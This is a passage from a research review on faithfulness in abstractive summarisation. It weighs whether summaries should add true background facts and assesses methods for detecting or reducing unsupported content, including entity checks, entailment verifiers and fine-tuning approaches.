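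## Should a summary be allowed to add true facts?

An editor who learns that Wimblington is in Cambridgeshire must still decide whether a summary of the fire should name the county. Some researchers would keep any true addition that helps the reader, but the best-known tests allow only what the source supports. The choice depends largely on how often additions are wrong and how much harm the wrong ones do.

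### The case for adding background

Maynez and colleagues defend additions, even though most of the ones they found were false. They argue that a person summarising a document in new words naturally draws on what they already know. A good sports report reflects an understanding of the game, and a summary for a particular audience should reflect an understanding of that audience. They therefore accept additions "if they lead to better summaries" and those summaries are true given the document and relevant background knowledge. They acknowledge that researchers have no consensus on this.

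Their rule allows an addition only if it is true and improves the summary, so a correct remark about Mont Blanc would not belong in a report about a strike at the Eiffel Tower. The rule would also have excluded most of what their own models added.

Cao and colleagues are more concerned with what the reader needs. The article about "Mr Juncker" reports a speech to the European Parliament about sharing out 120,000 asylum seekers among EU countries. BART added his title, European Commission President. Without it, a reader who didn't recognise the name would not know why his proposals mattered.

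This example probably makes additions look more necessary than they usually are, because XSum's articles lack their opening sentences, where a journalist would normally introduce Juncker. With the complete article, a summariser could often take a person's title from it.

### Instructions to use only the source

Vectara applies the strict position in its leaderboard prompt, which restricts the model to the information in the passage and then adds, "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge."

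The ban on inference is stricter than faithfulness requires, since it would rule out totals that the source supports, such as the count of three fugitives. Models presumably don't follow the ban literally, because it is hard to condense a document in new words without inferring anything.

Each request in FACTS Grounding, the test by Jacovi and colleagues, comes with its own instruction. One reads "Do not rely on external knowledge or sources." Another is to avoid jargon and acronyms that the document doesn't explain. One of the judges' prompts makes an exception for world knowledge that is "truly trivial". Cheng and colleagues kept the same requests when they updated the test in December 2025.

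These instructions make sense for a test. A user who asks for the contents of one document and gets extra facts, even true ones, has not received what they asked for. But a good score shows only that a model can follow such an instruction, not that it should do the same without one. Jacovi and colleagues also told the people who wrote the requests to avoid tasks that need expert knowledge, where outside facts would help most.

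The strict rule is clearly right for one of their questions, in which the user supplies a document comparing economic systems and asks which famous economists it mentions. If the document doesn't mention Keynes, a model that lists him has answered wrongly, even though he was a famous economist.

People often read a summary to learn what a particular document contains. Suppose a lawyer asks for a summary of a witness statement. The statement doesn't give the colour of a car, but the summary describes the car as blue, which is correct according to another document in the file. The lawyer will believe that the witness remembered the colour, and may rely on that in court.

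The same assumption does little harm in the Juncker example. A reader might wrongly think the BBC article gave his title, but that would hardly ever lead to a bad decision. So the argument that readers attribute everything to the source is strong for summaries of evidence, contracts and research papers, but much weaker for a news summary that someone reads to find out what happened.

### Do people add context while models make things up?

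If Liu and colleagues are right that people more often add context and models more often fabricate, it would be reasonable to allow additions from a journalist but not from a model.

The researchers used five datasets of published human summaries and had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5 summarise the same sources. Four automatic methods split each summary into claims and checked them against both the source and the web. Human summaries scored highest on every dataset. The researchers then repeated the check using only the source as evidence.

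| Material | Human summaries | Average of the five models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese web novels | 0.843 | 0.780 | +0.063 |
| Science news | 0.689 | 0.741 | −0.052 |
| News from several articles | 0.816 | 0.751 | +0.065 |
| Conference talks | 0.798 | 0.734 | +0.064 |
| EU laws in 24 languages | 0.850 | 0.787 | +0.063 |

Each score is roughly the share of claims that the source supports. Human summaries scored lower than the models' only on science news, where they are news stories that explain research papers to the public. About 31% of the claims in those stories lacked support in the paper, compared with 26% in the models' summaries.

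With web search on, the human summaries of science papers were ahead again, so their score must have risen by over five points more than the models' average did. This fits the idea that science writers add a lot of true context.

However, the search may have favored the human summaries. In this dataset they are published news stories, so a search for a claim could find the same story it came from, which would not be independent confirmation. Liu and colleagues don't mention excluding those pages. The models' summaries were new, so they didn't have this advantage.

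The models and the original human writers also worked under different instructions. The prompts for four of the datasets barred the models from adding anything absent from the source. Only the science prompt allowed for explanation, as it included instructions to use plain language and to briefly define any unavoidable technical term in brackets. The human writers never saw these prompts, so the comparison can't show how often models and humans would add context if given the same task.

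The results also don't show that models mostly fabricate. Showing that would require counting how many claims that failed the source check were confirmed by the web, separately for people and models, and the published averages don't provide this count. One of the four methods may also have made the source-only scores less reliable, because it can approve a claim without consulting any evidence if GPT-5.4 is confident enough about it.

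The closest look at individual claims is a case study in which the five models wrote abstracts of the paper itself. Liu and colleagues found eight errors. For example, Claude named the wrong statistic for agreement between annotators and counted eight measures of language instead of seven. None of the eight was a true fact added from outside the paper. But the paper was unpublished, so the models could hardly have known any true background to add, which makes the case study a poor test of whether they would.

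One of the eight is also debatable. Gemini wrote that letting models grade their own summaries raises their scores mainly for informativeness and faithfulness. The researchers marked this as wrong because only the rankings for coherence and conciseness changed direction. Yet the average shifts in their results are slightly larger for the two qualities Gemini named (0.10 points against 0.08).

The human ratings don't settle the question either. Readers rated the human summaries as more faithful, but the guidelines let them give full marks to a claim they could verify only through outside references. In this report's terms, they were partly rating whether the summaries were true.

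Liu and colleagues could run a better test with material they already have. They paid people to write 120 new summaries from the same prompts the models received, because the models might have seen the published ones in training. They used the new summaries only for human ratings, but they could run both checks on them and compare the results claim by claim. For now, the evidence that people add more true context comes from one dataset out of five, and the claim about fabrication is mostly an assertion.

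### A dose that nobody prescribed

The case against additions is clearer in medicine. Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, studied summaries that explain a hospital stay to the patient. They trained Llama 2 70B on 100 summaries written by doctors, each paired with the section of the hospital record that describes the stay.

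To illustrate the results, they wrote an artificial note about a woman with heart failure, pneumonia and type 2 diabetes. She takes metformin, a common diabetes drug. In the note, someone has suggested increasing it after she leaves hospital, and her own doctor should adjust her diabetes medication. The note gives no dose, but Llama's summary included an instruction to increase her metformin "to 1000mg twice a day".

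That is an ordinary dose of metformin, which makes the error hard to spot. A reader could check in an encyclopaedia that doctors prescribe it, but not whether it was right for this woman. Poor kidney function can make a normal dose unsafe. Even if her doctor later chose that dose, the summary's instruction to take it would have come before anyone had decided. The missing number in the note was useful because it meant the decision was still open.

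The patient doesn't exist, so nobody was harmed. Llama 2 is also an old model, and the much stronger GPT-4 made far fewer unsupported statements in the same study. The example illustrates the kind of risk an added fact can create, but it doesn't show how often current models create it.

Doctors also add unsupported statements to their summaries. Two final-year medical students marked 286 passages in 100 summaries written by doctors, and 271 of them were unsupported rather than contradicted by the record. Hegselmann and colleagues argue that these usually aren't errors. A doctor may know something that nobody wrote down, that is in another part of the record, or that changed just before the patient went home. A model trained on such summaries learns to write the same kinds of sentence but doesn't have the doctor's first-hand information about the patient.

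The annotators then removed the unsupported passages from the 100 training summaries. A version of Llama trained on the cleaned set made 1.55 unsupported or contradicted statements per summary, down from 2.60. The number of important facts it left out did not rise, though it used more medical jargon (1.68 terms per summary instead of 1.05). These averages come from only 20 hospital stays, so the size of each change is uncertain, but they suggest that a summariser can be stricter without being less informative.

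As a compromise, the annotation rules in this study allow general medical advice that isn't in the record, such as "Please take your medications as prescribed", but no unsupported facts about the patient. The same distinction works fairly well for news. A summariser could add that Wimblington is in Cambridgeshire, which is true whatever happened there, but not the cause of the fire, which has to come from reporting.

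General advice is not always easy to distinguish from a claim about a particular patient's care. The Llama version trained on cleaned summaries generated advice for the woman to continue her medications as before admission. That sounds general, but the hospital had paused atorvastatin, one of her usual drugs, while she took an antibiotic.

An automatic check would not have solved the problem in 2024. GPT-4 found only about a fifth of the unsupported passages in the generated summaries, and 13% of the passages it marked were real errors. Hegselmann and colleagues also tried flagging every medical term that appeared in the summary but not in the note, much as Chen and colleagues flag names, but only 3.4% of those flags were right. A summary for patients is supposed to replace the doctor's terms with simpler ones, so a check on wording will raise many false alarms.

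### When an addition is worth the risk

A simple calculation helps to compare the metformin dose with Juncker's title. Let p be the probability that an addition is true, b the benefit of a true one and h the harm of a false one. On average, adding the fact does more good than harm only if

p × b > (1 − p) × h, which is the same as p > h / (b + h).

Cao and colleagues labeled the names and numbers that BART added, and about half were true, so the probability p that an addition was true was about 0.5. At that rate, additions were worthwhile only if a false one did no more harm, roughly, than a true one did good. If a wrong dose does 100 times as much harm as a right one does good, p has to be above 0.99 for adding a dose to be worthwhile.

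Newer models probably have a higher p, at least on familiar subjects, which strengthens the case for letting them add background to ordinary news. A higher p doesn't help much with the dose, because a model can't know a decision that no doctor has made. An average p also hides large differences between facts, such as the first names of Juncker and the footballer Graham.

Readers can't see these probabilities, and those who most need background are the least able to notice when it is wrong. Maynez and colleagues found a summary that gave the correct year of the London mayoral election but also said that a Conservative MP with the invented name "Zac Goldwin" wanted to be Labour's candidate. Readers who follow British politics would notice the error, but others might accept the name, the party and the year together.

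A program could also have worked out the year, 2016, from the publication date and the article's statement that the current mayor will step down "next year". This is safer than relying on the model's memory, and a developer could allow this kind of addition without allowing guesses.

### Marking what was added

A summary could instead keep its additions separate and say where each came from:

> A pay dispute has closed the Eiffel Tower. [Not in the article: the tower is in Paris. Source: Wikipedia.]

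The first sentence then has to follow from the article, and the note has to follow from Wikipedia. The reader gets the background and can still see what the article left out. The bracketed definitions that Liu and colleagues requested for science news do this less well, because brackets alone don't show whether a definition came from the paper.

There is some evidence that notes help models as well, since Gemma-3 12B became less faithful when Zahraei and colleagues banned its corrective notes.

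The main difficulty is that the model has to identify which statements it added. GPT-5 failed to detect most of the sentences in VeriGray that depended on outside knowledge. If a model marks two additions and misses a third, readers may trust the third more than they would in a summary with no marks, because they will assume that everything unmarked comes from the article. A source cited for an addition may also fail to support it, as Petrova found for some claims in Google's AI Overviews.

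Current tests also give developers little reason to let models add labelled background. Vectara's prompt forbids any explanation outside the summary. The FACTS Grounding judges fail a whole response for one unsupported claim, and the instructions that Jacovi and colleagues published make no exception for claims labelled as background. A model that marked a true addition would probably score worse than one that left it out.

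Marks help only if readers notice and understand them, and neither Liu and colleagues nor Hegselmann and colleagues tested whether they do. Researchers could give three groups the same summary, with the additions unmarked for one group, in plain brackets for the second, and labelled with their origin for the third. They could then ask each reader which facts came from the article. Some of the marked summaries should also leave one addition unmarked, to test whether the other marks make readers less careful about it.

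## Do fixes that judge whole statements work better?

A program has to recognise true but unsupported statements before it can mark them or keep them out of a summary. Chen and colleagues checked one name or number at a time, as did Cao and colleagues when they penalised suspect names in training and Dong and colleagues when they refilled blanks from Wikidata. Other methods check every word or claim, so in principle they can also catch invented causes and swapped roles.

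Methods that judge whole statements made summaries more faithful in several tests. There is less evidence that they work better than checking names, because researchers have rarely compared the two on the same model. Researchers have also rarely checked whether the summaries improved only by copying more of the source.

### Counting the names that appear in the source

In 2021, Nan and colleagues proposed a simple measure called precision-source:

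precision-source = entities in both the summary and the source / entities in the summary

The sentence "A pay dispute has closed the Eiffel Tower for good" scores 100% because the strike report mentions the Eiffel Tower and the measure does not check "for good".

Nan and colleagues also removed reference summaries from the training data if they contained names missing from the source. *Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency* (2022) reports that precision-source was always higher on filtered datasets than on the originals, especially for XSum and research papers. Higher scores were almost guaranteed, because the filter and the score both check whether names appear in the source. They don't show whether the rest of each summary improved.

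Akani, Favre and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing named entity hallucination risk to ensure faithful summary generation*, used the measure to choose between finished summaries. They had BART write 77 summaries of each CNN/DM article by varying how it picked the next word. Their program kept the summaries with the highest precision-source, then took the one BART rated most probable. They repeated the experiment on XSum, with these results:

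| How the program chose a summary | ROUGE-1 | Entities not in the article | Summaries with at least one such entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART's ordinary method | 45.3 | 27.7% | 52.5% |
| Most probable of the varied summaries | 40.3 | 31.1% | 61.2% |
| Most strongly entailed by the article | 40.9 | 27.1% | 55.0% |
| Highest precision-source | 40.2 | 6.9% | 21.5% |

The loss of five ROUGE points comes almost entirely from using a more varied set of summaries, since the most probable summary in that set scored about the same. Choosing by precision-source removed most of the outside names, while choosing by entailment removed few. But the table counts only names and numbers, so it can't show which method produced more faithful summaries.

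Akani and colleagues count a true addition as an error if readers would need outside knowledge to confirm it. In a manual check of CNN/DM summaries, 71% of the entities that were not in the article were errors by this standard. Of the entities that were in the article, 10% were used in the wrong context, and the precision-source metric counts these as correct.

### Choosing summaries by their numbers

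Zhao, Cohen and Webber (2020), in *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, focused on dates, sums of money and other quantities. A summariser like BART keeps several candidate summaries as it writes and normally outputs the most probable. Their program, HERMAN, instead picks the candidate whose quantities it scores as best supported by the article.

They trained it on pairs much like those that Chen and colleagues later used: XSum's reference summaries, labelled "verified", and "unverified" copies with swapped quantities. The training loss has two parts:

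L = αL_Y + (1 − α)L_z

L_Y penalises mistakes in labelling each word as part of a verified quantity, part of an unverified quantity, or neither, while L_z penalises mistakes in labelling the whole summary. Zhao and colleagues set α to 0.66, which gives the word labels about twice as much weight as the summary label.

L_z applies to the whole summary, but the two versions differ only in their quantities, so HERMAN, like Chen and colleagues' classifier, doesn't learn to catch wrong verbs or causes. It may also learn to accept true but unsupported numbers. About 55% of XSum's reference summaries contain a quantity, but fewer than 16% of those in the test set contain one that also appears in the article. Many "verified" examples must contain numbers that the article doesn't give, at least not in the same form.

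With BART, HERMAN raised ROUGE-1 from 44.6 to 44.8. Choosing the shortest candidate raised it to 45.4, although those summaries contained fewer quantities. Three volunteers compared 37 pairs of summaries that differed mainly in one quantity. All three agreed on 19 pairs, preferring HERMAN's choice in 12 and the original in 7. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance more than a third of the time.

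One of the 12 shows how a correct number can hide a wrong claim. According to the article, a tax on insurance was rising from 6% to 9.5%. In the original summary, car insurance premiums were increasing by 9%, and in HERMAN's choice, by 9.5%. All three volunteers preferred HERMAN's choice, even though 9.5% was the new tax rate, not the increase in premiums.

### Checking whether the source entails the summary

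Maynez and colleagues tried a broader check in 2020. They trained BERT to estimate the probability that one text entails another. They then used it to choose among four models' summaries for each of 500 XSum articles, picking the one with the highest entailment probability. The check counts a true statement as an error if the article doesn't entail it.

The share of faithful summaries rose from 26.9% for the best single model to 31.5%, or about 23 more summaries out of 500. ROUGE-1 fell from 38.4 to 35.9, partly because the other three models were weaker. The share of summaries that were unfaithful but true hardly changed, falling from 7.8% to 7.1%. Further training on human labels recovered over half of the lost ROUGE but raised the faithful share only to 31.7%.

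Researchers have also used entailment to filter training data. The filter in *mFACE* (2022) keeps a summary only if a model puts the probability of entailment above 50%. In all but three of 45 languages, fewer than half of the summaries passed. Scottish Gaelic was left with 557 of its 1,313 examples, which gives a summariser much less to learn from. In *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency*, a filter based on consistency scores kept 58% of XSum's training examples.

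### Blocking unsupported words as the model writes

King and colleagues intervene earlier, while BART is still writing. Their program, PINOCCHIO, applies eight rules to each likely next word and allows the word if it passes any of them. The rules look for three signs that a word is safe:

- BART is confident about its choice.
- The part of the source that BART is drawing on contains similar words.
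- The word is very common, like "the".

If none of the likely next words passes, the program deletes the previous word and tries a different one. After repeated failures, it can decline to write a summary.

Human raters gave 42% of PINOCCHIO's XSum summaries top marks for consistency with the article, compared with 29% of BART's. But PINOCCHIO produced only 211 summaries to BART's 282, so it yielded about eight more fully consistent summaries (89 instead of 81) and 71 fewer summaries overall. The gain was larger for descriptions of scientific concepts, where the number with top marks rose from about 56 to 82. Fluency fell slightly in both tests.

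King and colleagues want to remove unsupported statements whether or not they are true, but the confidence rule works against this. BART's confidence that "Jean-Claude" comes before "Juncker" is presumably very high, so the rule could let that true addition through. Checking words one at a time can also miss a change in meaning. One remaining kind of error was confusing "has a long history of being used for" with "is the model of choice for".

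### Training on marked mistakes

More recently, in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to mark unfaithful passages in summaries by weaker models. They collected about 112,000 summaries of news articles and chats, written by four models with between one and eight billion parameters. GPT-4o's instructions cover any information "not present in the source", so additions should count as errors even when they are true.

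Most of an unfaithful summary can be fine. In the unfaithful XSum summaries by Llama 3.1 8B, the largest of the four models, GPT-4o marked only about 12% of the text. Huang and colleagues therefore tried to train the models to avoid the marked passages while also learning from summaries without any marks. They compared three methods, where p is the probability that the model gives to a marked word:

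- **Gradient ascent** minimises log p.
- **Unlikelihood training** minimises −log(1 − p).
- **Task vector negation** trains one copy of the model on faithful summaries and another on unfaithful ones. It then moves the original model's weights towards the first copy and away from the second.

With natural logarithms, the unlikelihood loss is 2.30 when p is 0.9 but only 0.11 when p is 0.1, and it approaches zero as p does. Training therefore does little to a word once it is improbable. Gradient ascent lowers log p, which has no lower limit, so training keeps reducing the word's probability however small it gets. This probably explains why giving the marked words more weight under gradient ascent destroyed the models' ability to write coherent text.

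The table shows two automatic scores for Llama 3.1 8B. The first is from GPT-4o, on a scale from 1 to 5. The second is from AlignScore, a separate verifier, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | CNN/DM | Chats | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful summaries only | 4.73; 0.900 | 4.58; 0.900 | 4.59; 0.906 |
| Gradient ascent | 4.74; 0.901 | 4.64; 0.918 | 4.63; 0.909 |
| Unlikelihood training | 4.80; 0.915 | 4.75; 0.918 | 4.70; 0.919 |
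| Task vector negation | 4.79; 0.924 | 4.76; 0.928 | 4.69; 0.935 |

The AlignScore results are better evidence than the GPT-4o scores, because GPT-4o also marked the training data. Both scores improved, but neither shows how many errors disappeared, and no human readers checked the summaries.

A check on names can't detect the error in one example. In a chat, Robert agrees to collect some balloons for Pam and asks her to text him the shop's address. The model trained only on faithful summaries wrote that Robert provides the address. After unlikelihood training, the model correctly wrote that he asks for it. After task vector negation, the model made a new mistake, writing that Pam wants help with shopping, cooking and cleaning, which she was going to do herself.

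### Training on inserted errors

Artificial errors like those that Chen and colleagues used can be a poor guide to real ones. Lee, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summaries Using Entity Retrieval*, trained a program to correct swapped names. It reached 91% accuracy on artificial errors but corrected only 7 of 62 faulty summaries written by real summarisers.

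Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *TrueBrief*, inserted a wider range of errors into summaries. They replaced names and numbers with false values, and had a language model rewrite one or more sentences to add extra details. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train a model to prefer the original summary to the damaged one. This method penalises the extra details even if they are true.

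For one pair of summaries, the loss is

−log σ(β(w − l)).

w is the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed the probability of the good summary, and l is the same for the damaged one. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a setting, here 0.5. The loss starts at 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the good summary and halves that of the damaged one, w − l is about 1.39 and the loss falls to 0.41.

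The loss depends on the whole summary, so the model can learn from any difference between the two versions, including differences in style. Lakara and colleagues warn that careless edits can teach the model style instead of faithfulness.

The study tested several kinds of damage on Qwen2.5 0.5B, a very small model. GPT-4o split each new summary into statements and checked them against the source.

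| Errors in the damaged summaries | Share of statements supported |
|---|---|
| No damaged summaries used | 0.73 |
| False names and numbers | 0.71 |
| False names and numbers, few added details | 0.77 |
| False names and numbers, many added details | 0.71 |
| All of these | 0.74 |

This is close to a direct comparison of narrow and broad training. Training against false names alone didn't help, but also including a few added details raised the score by four points. However, the score of 0.77 has a standard deviation of 0.04, so the difference could be chance. There is also no test of added details without false names.

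The advantage disappeared in larger models. Ordinary training on good summaries and DPO both averaged 0.93 with three billion parameters and 0.96 with seven billion. But in a sample of 100 summaries by the trained three-billion-parameter model, 31 had less than 90% of their statements supported.

### Better verifiers and smaller claims

A verifier can reject a summary or choose the best of several, as the entailment model did for Maynez and colleagues. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to judge whether a document supports a claim and to explain its verdict. It learned first from labelled examples with explanations by DeepSeek-V3.2. It then practised on new examples and could earn three points for each answer:

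- one for the correct verdict
- one if the explanation helped an untrained Llama model reach the correct verdict
- one for the correct format

Across 12 datasets, FaithLens had an average F1 score of 86.4, compared with 86.1 for GPT-5.2 and 56.3 for Llama before training. FaithLens did better on XSum summaries (79.0 against about 73), while GPT-5.2 did better on CNN/DM (87.9 against 84.9). The overall difference is tiny, but running FaithLens on 1,200 examples cost about $0.10, compared with $15.30 for GPT-5.2.

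Si and colleagues count a claim as an error if it can't be verified from the document, so true additions should be marked as errors. Their scores don't show whether this happens, because they don't separate true additions from false ones. They also used a version of the datasets from which Seo and colleagues had removed debatable cases, including some that depended on outside knowledge.

Another approach is to split a summary into smaller claims. "The Eiffel Tower in Paris has closed" contains a claim that the strike report supports and one that it doesn't, and a verifier that judges the whole sentence might overlook the second. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, had a language model extract the claims. They also divided the source into overlapping sections of different sizes. An existing entailment model,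 which they did not train further, then scored each claim:

score = highest probability that a section entails the claim − highest probability that a section contradicts it

If any score is zero or less, the program flags the summary. Otherwise, it flags the summary if the geometric mean of the scores is below 0.5.

This formula has trouble with true additions because the source neither entails nor contradicts them. Suppose one addition scores 0.02 and every supported claim scores 0.9. With two supported claims, the geometric mean is 0.25, and the program flags the summary. With nine, the mean is 0.62, and the summary passes despite containing the same addition. Oukelmoun and colleagues state that their tests cover only intrinsic errors.

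The entailment model found 52% of the unfaithful summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles when it compared each whole summary with the full article. When it compared individual claims with sections of the article, it found between 96% and 100%, depending on which language model extracted the claims. But the share of its flags that were correct fell from 83% to between 58% and 64%.

This test changed two things at once, so splitting the summary may not explain the gain. Si and colleagues tested splitting claims on its own with ten verifiers, and no average score changed by more than half a point. FaithLens rose from 86.4 to 86.6, while GPT-5.2 fell from 86.1 to 85.9. Splitting claims seems to add little to a verifier that is already good, though many of the claims may already have been short.

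### Do these methods just copy more?

Maynez and colleagues point out that an article always entails its own first sentence, so an entailment check would accept that sentence as a summary. If the newer methods work mainly by encouraging copying, people might as well use an extractive summariser, which costs less to run.

A common measure of copying is the share of word sequences in a summary that do not occur in the source. King and colleagues report this share for the reference summaries, but not for PINOCCHIO's own summaries. About 90% of two-word sequences are new in XSum's reference summaries, compared with 58% in CNN/DM's. Huang and colleagues and Lakara and colleagues report no measure of copying, so copying remains a possible explanation for their results.

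Two systems provide indirect clues. PINOCCHIO allows words that resemble the relevant part of the source, which must encourage some copying. It intervened about 0.15 times per summary on XSum but almost never on CNN/DM, where BART already stays closer to the article's wording. *Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency* describes a summariser designed to copy names from the source. One version copied too much, including unimportant names such as the State Department.

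Other evidence suggests that copying isn't the whole explanation. In the summary with Robert's role corrected, he requests the shop's address, while in the chat he tells Pam to "just text me the address". So in at least that case, training fixed the error without making the model copy the sentence.

A summary can also easily avoid errors by leaving things out, and Lakara and colleagues found that shorter summaries tended to score higher for faithfulness. They therefore measured completeness too. The smallest model's completeness score rose slightly with DPO, from 2.57 to 2.66 out of 5, so the model didn't improve by omitting more. Copying long sentences could still raise both the faithfulness and completeness scores.

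### The missing comparison

None of these studies uses human readers and the same current model to compare checking names with checking whole statements. Akani and colleagues used the same model for both checks but measured only names and numbers. *Improving Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summarization via Data Distillation* (2024) compares filtering training data by entities with filtering it by whole summaries, but the data trains a program that corrects summaries written by BART. The program could correct some errors whether its training data was filtered by either method or not at all.

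Broader methods clearly have an advantage on errors like Robert's address, which a check on names can't detect. For unsupported names, a narrow check may well be better, since it removed far more of them than entailment did in the test by Akani and colleagues. The two could also work together. It is unclear how much either would improve the best models of late 2026, because the summarisers in these experiments had at most eight billion parameters.

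A fair test would have one current model write ten summaries of each article. One program would choose the summary with the highest precision-source, and another would choose with a verifier such as FaithLens. As a control, a third program would ignore whether the article supports the summary and choose one that copies about as much as the verifier's choice. If the verifier's choices were more faithful than the control's, copying could not explain the difference.

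Readers who didn't know how each summary was chosen would then label every statement as supported, true but unsupported, or false, and rate how much of the article the summary covers. Their labels would show whether the verifier removes true additions as reliably as false ones. Of the studies above, only the one by Maynez and colleagues counted true but unsupported summaries before and after a broad check, and the share barely changed.
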